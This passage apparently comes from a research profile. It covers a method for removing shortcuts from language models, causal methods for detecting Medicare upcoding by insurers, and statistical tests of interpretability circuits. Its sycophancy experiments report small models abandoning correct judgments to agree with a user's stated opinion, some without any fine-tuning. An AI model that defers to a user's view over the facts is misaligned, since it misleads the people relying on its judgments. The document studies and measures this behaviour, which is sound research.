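- **Strength:** If changing the shortcut barely alters the predictions, the choice of weights hardly matters, and the method uses uniform ones.
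- **Collapse:** If one shortcut value typically receives more than 80% of the weight, the model-based weights may reflect a flaw in the edits or in the model's probabilities.
- **Alignment:** Biographies that look more like those of paralegals should give more weight to the copy about a woman. The check requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between the weight and the model's average prediction.

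The method uses model-based weights only if all three checks pass, and otherwise returns to uniform weights. Returning to uniform weights by mistake should worsen only calibration, while bad model-based weights could also worsen the ranking.

### Tests on maths grading and occupations

One test concerned sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with its user. The model had to judge whether the solution to a maths problem was correct, after reading a sentence in which the user called it correct, called it incorrect or expressed uncertainty. In the training data, the user called 95% of the incorrect solutions incorrect, compared with 5% of the correct ones. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model relying on the user's opinion would usually be wrong.

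The other test was the choice between paralegals and attorneys, again with the pattern reversed. Both tests used six small open models from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 billion to 12 billion parameters. Some versions were fine-tuned (trained further) on the biased data, either on every token (word or word fragment) or on the answer alone. The table shows the average AUROC across the six models.

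| Task and fine-tuning | Original model | With weighted edits | Fine-tuned on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, all tokens | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Maths, answer only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| Maths, none | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
| Occupation, all tokens | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, answer only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Occupation, none | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

An AUROC of 0.062 means that the original models ranked an incorrect solution above a correct one about 94% of the time. The 0.113 without fine-tuning is more worrying, because those models already followed the user's opinion even though nobody had planted that shortcut. In the occupation test, models without fine-tuning relied much less on gender, so there was less to correct.

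The edits remove the bias but cannot make a model better at maths. Without fine-tuning, the corrected models judged 56.5% of the solutions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The edits also reduce performance when the shortcut still holds. On maths data with the same pattern as in training, the models fine-tuned on all tokens scored 0.961 without the edits and 0.725 with them. The method therefore makes sense only when the user expects the correlation to change or objects to relying on it.

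The checks mostly led to sensible choices. They usually selected model-based weights after fine-tuning on all tokens, which trains a model to predict the text as well as the answer. They always selected uniform weights for models fine-tuned on the answer alone. This avoided a much lower score in the occupation test, where uniform weights scored 0.945 and model-based weights would have scored 0.814.

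Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the user must know the shortcut and its possible values, as in the 2022 method. Their theory also assumes that the edits are accurate and that the shift affects only the correlation between shortcut and label. Model-based weights require the probabilities of the input text, which many commercial services do not provide. A simple rule was enough to replace an opinion in the maths test, but the researchers changed the gender in the biographies with Claude Opus, a much more capable model than the six under test. A user with access to such a model might get better results by asking it for the classification directly. The results do not show how much the method would help the strongest current models.

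### Public statements on AI safety

In their 2026 paper, Makar and her co-authors call reliance on shortcuts "a major obstacle to LLM safety and reliability". Their examples include a model that abandons a correct answer when the user objects and one that uses demographic stereotypes to make decisions about people. In their 2022 paper, Zheng and Makar caution that a model trained with their method might still encode some biases. They add that anyone using the method for fairness may prefer to specify the sensitive characteristic rather than let an algorithm select it.

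Makar also co-authored a paper, listed in the NSF Public Access Repository, on a course that teaches trainee doctors to evaluate medical AI. In a 2023 pilot with 23 residents at Michigan, median test scores rose for three of the course's four modules but not for the one on ethics and law.

Makar's home page, the notes for her 2022 Casual Inference episode and the papers discussed here contain no statement by her on catastrophic risk from AI or on how governments should regulate AI.

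## Detecting gamed data and testing circuits in language models

Shortcuts such as ward numbers mislead a model by accident, but people also mislead models by changing features to get a better decision, which computer scientists call gaming. Makar and her Michigan colleagues have studied gaming in Medicare.

People on Medicare can get their insurance directly from the government, through Traditional Medicare, or from a private insurer, through Medicare Advantage. The government pays private insurers for each member, and pays more for sicker members. It sets the amount with a public formula that predicts a member's costs from demographic details and recent diagnoses. The insurers report those diagnoses themselves, so an insurer that reports an additional cancer diagnosis gets more money whether or not the member has cancer.

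Reporting diagnoses that members do not have is called upcoding and is illegal. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, estimate that it costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year, even though the government spent about $100 million on audits in 2023. Audits often miss fraud and are hard to scale, so it matters which insurers the government audits first.

### Ranking insurers by willingness to game

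The simplest plan is to audit the insurers that report the most diagnoses, but some of them may just have sicker members. Trenton Chang, the paper's lead author, and his colleagues model each insurer as choosing the diagnosis rate $d$ that maximises

$$R(d)-\lambda\,c(d-d^*)$$

Here $d^*$ is the true rate among the insurer's members, $R$ is the payment, and $c$ is the cost of exaggerating, such as producing false evidence or risking a penalty. The number $\lambda$ is the insurer's "gaming deterrence", and a higher value means the insurer is less willing to game.

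The paper illustrates the problem with two insurers. The payment equals the reported rate and the cost is the square of the exaggeration, so each insurer adds $1/(2\lambda)$ to its true rate, where $\lambda$ is its deterrence. Insurer 1 has a deterrence of 10 and a true disease rate of 5%, so it adds 5 percentage points and reports 10%. Insurer 2 has a deterrence of 30 and a true rate of 12%, so it adds 1.7 points and reports about 14%. An auditor who sees only the reported rates will suspect Insurer 2, although half of Insurer 1's diagnoses are false, compared with about one in eight of Insurer 2's.

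The auditor cannot calculate the deterrence either, because the true rates are unknown. Insurer 1 reported 10%, so its true rate could be anything from 0 to 10%, and its deterrence could be anything from 5 upwards. For Insurer 2, the lower limit on deterrence is 3.66. Ranking the insurers by these lower limits would again make Insurer 2 look worse.

Comparing what both insurers would report for the same members gives the correct order. For Insurer 1's members, Insurer 1 reports 10% and Insurer 2 would report 6.7%. For Insurer 2's members, Insurer 1 would report 17% and Insurer 2 reports about 14%. Insurer 1's figure is higher in both cases. Chang and colleagues prove that the insurer with the lower deterrence always reports more for the same members if three conditions hold. All insurers must face the same payments and costs, payments must not rise faster and faster with the diagnosis rate,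 and each further exaggeration must cost more than the last.

The researchers can use causal inference to estimate what an insurer would report for another insurer's members, because this is a potential outcome. The insurer is the treatment, and the members' characteristics are the confounders. The researchers train a model to predict whether an insurer would report a diagnosis for a particular member. They use it to compare every pair of insurers on the same members, then rank the insurers by the results. The estimates don't have to be very accurate, because the ranking depends only on which insurer in each pair would report more.

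The first test used simulated data on 20 insurers with 500 members each. When the insurers' members differed greatly, seven audits guided by the best causal method found 86% of the five worst offenders on average. Seven audits guided by an anomaly detector, which looks for unusual records, found 52%. Gamed records are often not unusual, particularly if gaming is common.

The advantage disappeared when the insurers' members were alike. On a score that averages over every possible number of audits, the same causal method got 0.61 and the anomaly detector 0.65. This makes sense because the method corrects for differences between members, and here there were none. But a second causal method scored 0.76 on the same data. When the members differed most, the second method fell to 0.70 and the first rose to 0.84. An auditor would therefore need to check how much the insurers' members differ before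 choosing a method. The simulation satisfied all the assumptions behind the ranking, so it can't show how well the ranking works when those assumptions fail.

The evidence from real data is much weaker. Claims from private insurers are not widely available, so the researchers studied doctors and hospitals paid through Traditional Medicare, who may also gain from adding diagnoses. They used records of 37,893 patients, treated each US state as a single insurer, and ranked the states by their reporting of diabetes. Nobody knows the true ranking, so they compared theirs with 104 statistics on each state's health care.

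Four of the five strongest positive correlations were with measures of for-profit care, which fits the suspicion that for-profit providers upcode more. But the largest correlation was only 0.29 (p = 0.036), and the other four weren't statistically significant. With 104 comparisons, about five should be significant by chance. The method also assumes that the patients' earlier diagnoses are accurate, but the same providers may have exaggerated those too.

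### Separating false diagnoses from real ones

The ranking treats every difference in reporting between comparable members as gaming. Private insurers, however, say they report more disease because they offer more screening and home visits, and so find conditions that Traditional Medicare misses. Zapzalka and colleagues developed a method to separate false reports from real changes in members' health and to estimate the misreporting rate, the share of reported diagnoses that are false.

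The method relies on the fact that a false diagnosis has no effect on later health. Metastatic cancer makes a person more likely to die within the year, but a false record of it does not. If some of an insurer's cancer diagnoses are false, cancer will seem less deadly among its members than it really is. The size of the gap reveals the misreporting rate:

$$\text{misreporting rate}=\frac{\tau'-\tau}{\delta'}$$

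Here $\tau'$ is the effect the disease should have on members with the diagnosis, estimated from data that nobody had a reason to falsify. $\tau$ is the effect observed in the insurer's own data, and $\delta'$ is the effect the disease would have on members without the diagnosis. The rate is the expected effect minus the observed effect, divided by the effect the disease would have had on the people falsely reported to have it. The method uses members without the diagnosis to represent those people, which assumes that the insurer picks them at random from everyone who does not have the disease.

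Suppose the disease should raise the chance of death by 0.4 in both groups, but the insurer's data show a rise of only 0.3. The misreporting rate is (0.4 − 0.3)/0.4, or 25%. If a quarter of the diagnoses are false, the other three quarters produce an average effect of 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, which matches the data.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated loan applications, in which some applicants falsely claimed to have a job. They took age, sex, education and marital status from 30,000 real credit card records and simulated the rest. Over 100 repetitions, the average estimate stayed close to the true misreporting rate, even when many applicants had really found work. A simpler method that attributed the whole change in reported employment to lying was accurate only when no applicants had found work. The new method's estimates varied more when employment had little effect on the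 later outcome, so the researchers recommend using the outcome that the feature affects most strongly.

For the Medicare study, the researchers needed earlier diagnoses that were free of upcoding by private insurers, so that they could adjust for confounding. They chose 166,539 people who had spent all of 2018 in Traditional Medicare and joined a private plan in 2019, so the earlier diagnoses came from their time under government insurance. The researchers estimated the expected effects from about 868,000 people who had stayed in Traditional Medicare, using death in 2019 as the outcome.

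The study had no true misreporting rates to compare with, but diagnoses that bring insurers no extra payment provided a check. Insurers have no reason to falsify these diagnoses, so their misreporting rates should be close to zero.

| Diagnosis | Extra payment? | Estimated share false | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delirium and encephalopathy | No | −1% | −10% to 6% |
| Fluid or air around the lungs | No | −2% | −7% to 1% |
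| Protein-calorie malnutrition | Yes | 17% | 5% to 24% |
| Metastatic cancer and acute leukaemia | Yes | 15% | 3% to 25% |
| Paralysis or weakness on one side | Yes | 21% | 3% to 31% |
| Heart or lung failure and shock | Yes | 4% | 1% to 15% |

The check worked, although it covered only two diagnoses and the interval for delirium does not rule out some misreporting. Of the eight diagnoses studied that bring extra payment, the four in the table had estimated rates significantly above zero, while the intervals for the other four included zero. The result for malnutrition is the most convincing because experts had long suspected insurers of over-reporting it, and the government later removed it from the payment formula.

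The researchers also compared misreporting of metastatic cancer across the four largest insurers and a fifth group that combined all the smaller ones. Two of the five had misreporting rates significantly above zero. For delirium, none of the five rates differed significantly from zero.

All of these estimates assume no unobserved confounding. Suppose a disease raises the chance of death by 0.3, but frail people are more likely both to have it and to die. If the records omit frailty, the disease may appear to raise the chance of death by 0.4 in Traditional Medicare. Now suppose that few frail people join private plans, so an honest insurer's data show the true effect of 0.3. The formula would then imply that 25% of the insurer's diagnoses are false when none are. If frailty distorted both sets of data equally, the error would largely cancel out, because the formula compares one with the other.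 The estimates are therefore least reliable when people who join private plans differ from those who stay in Traditional Medicare in ways the records don't show. Zapzalka and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using sensitivity analysis to address it in future work.

The method also assumes that a disease has the same effect on similar people in both kinds of insurance. If a private insurer treats cancer better, or its screening finds milder cases, cancer will be less deadly among its members and the formula will wrongly indicate false reporting. The near-zero results for delirium and lung conditions are evidence against a general difference of this kind, but insurers could still differ in their care for cancer alone.

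The two papers also differ on Traditional Medicare. Zapzalka and colleagues assume that nobody there has a reason to falsify diagnoses, while Chang and colleagues looked for upcoding there. If some Traditional Medicare diagnoses are false, the expected effects are too small and the method underestimates misreporting by private insurers.

Both papers warn about wrongful accusations. Zapzalka and colleagues worry that their method could be used against organisations without the resources to defend themselves, and recommend assessing its impact whenever it is used. Chang and colleagues suggest first running their ranking alongside existing audits without acting on it. These precautions seem necessary because such an estimate can justify an audit but cannot show that any particular diagnosis is false.

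### Testing circuits in language models

Researchers who study a language model can disable any part of it and run it again on the same text, whereas the Medicare researchers could not remove a diagnosis from a patient's history and observe the same year again. Many use such experiments to look for circuits, which are small parts of a neural network said to carry out particular tasks, such as working out which person a sentence refers to. If models work this way, circuits could help people explain a model's behaviour and correct it.

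Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests of whether a proposed circuit qualifies as one. Claudia Shi of Columbia University is the first author, Makar is the seventh of eight, and David Blei is the last. They describe a model as a graph of components and connections, and a circuit as a subset of those connections. To run a circuit alone, they replace the signals on all other connections with zeros, or with signals from a similar text that lacks the key information.

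An ideal circuit meets three criteria, each with its own test:

- **It preserves the model's performance.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs. The test allows a margin of 10 percentage points.
- **It contains everything relevant to the task.** After the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
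- **It has no unnecessary connections.** Removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find irrelevant connections for comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and assume that these contribute nothing.

They tested six circuits from earlier research. Two were in small networks that other researchers had built from written programs, so the correct circuit was known. One program reversed a sequence and the other calculated how often a symbol occurred. Researchers had found the other four circuits in trained models:

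- The induction circuit continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.
- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a computer program.
- The indirect-object circuit completes sentences such as "Ann and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to" with "Ann".
- The greater-than circuit makes sure that a war that began in 1973 ends in a later year.

The last two are in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and the other two are in even smaller models.

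| Circuit | Preserves performance | Contains everything relevant | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built from programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The paper contradicts itself on the docstring circuit. The main results list it as having no unnecessary connections, but an appendix states that fewer than half of its connections mattered significantly more than the irrelevant ones.

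All four circuits from trained models failed the first test by a wide margin. The indirect-object circuit did better than the full model on 24% of inputs, and the induction circuit on only 3%. This test is very strict because it counts how often a circuit does worse, not by how much, so a circuit that was slightly worse on every input would fail as badly as a useless one. The second test may be too lenient, because a circuit passes if the test finds no significant relationship, which can also happen when there is too little data to detect one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real failure.

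They also designed two flexible tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the full model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. So although these circuits failed all three strict tests, they had clearly captured something about how the model does the task. The researchers could also remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model.

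The other flexible test exposed a problem with the common practice of judging a circuit by removing it and measuring how much worse the model performs. For the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing every connection in the model. This happened when the researchers replaced the removed signals with signals from a similar text, but not when they replaced them with zeros. The damage therefore depends partly on the method of removal and is not enough to show that a circuit is good.

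Later researchers have built on the tests. People often try many candidate circuits and keep adjusting them, which makes a lucky result more likely. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers measures of uncertainty that remain valid during such a search. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents an algorithm that finds circuits in which every component is provably necessary, meaning that removing any one of them stops the circuit from matching the model.

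The most direct response, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. They found apparently significant brain activity because they had deliberately not corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper argues that AI researchers make similar mistakes, since several of their methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It describes the tests by Shi and colleagues as the closest existing version of what it recommends, and proposes extending such testing to other kinds of explanation. But it also argues that better statistics cannot solve the deeper problem that several incompatible circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well.

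In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that does the indirect-object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. Both circuits chose the right name every time. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96. When the researchers removed either circuit, the rest of the model chose correctly about 46% of the time, no better than guessing, even though it still contained most of the other circuit. A removal test would therefore have suggested that each circuit was the only one. Even a circuit that passed all three strict tests might be only one of several ways the model can do the task.
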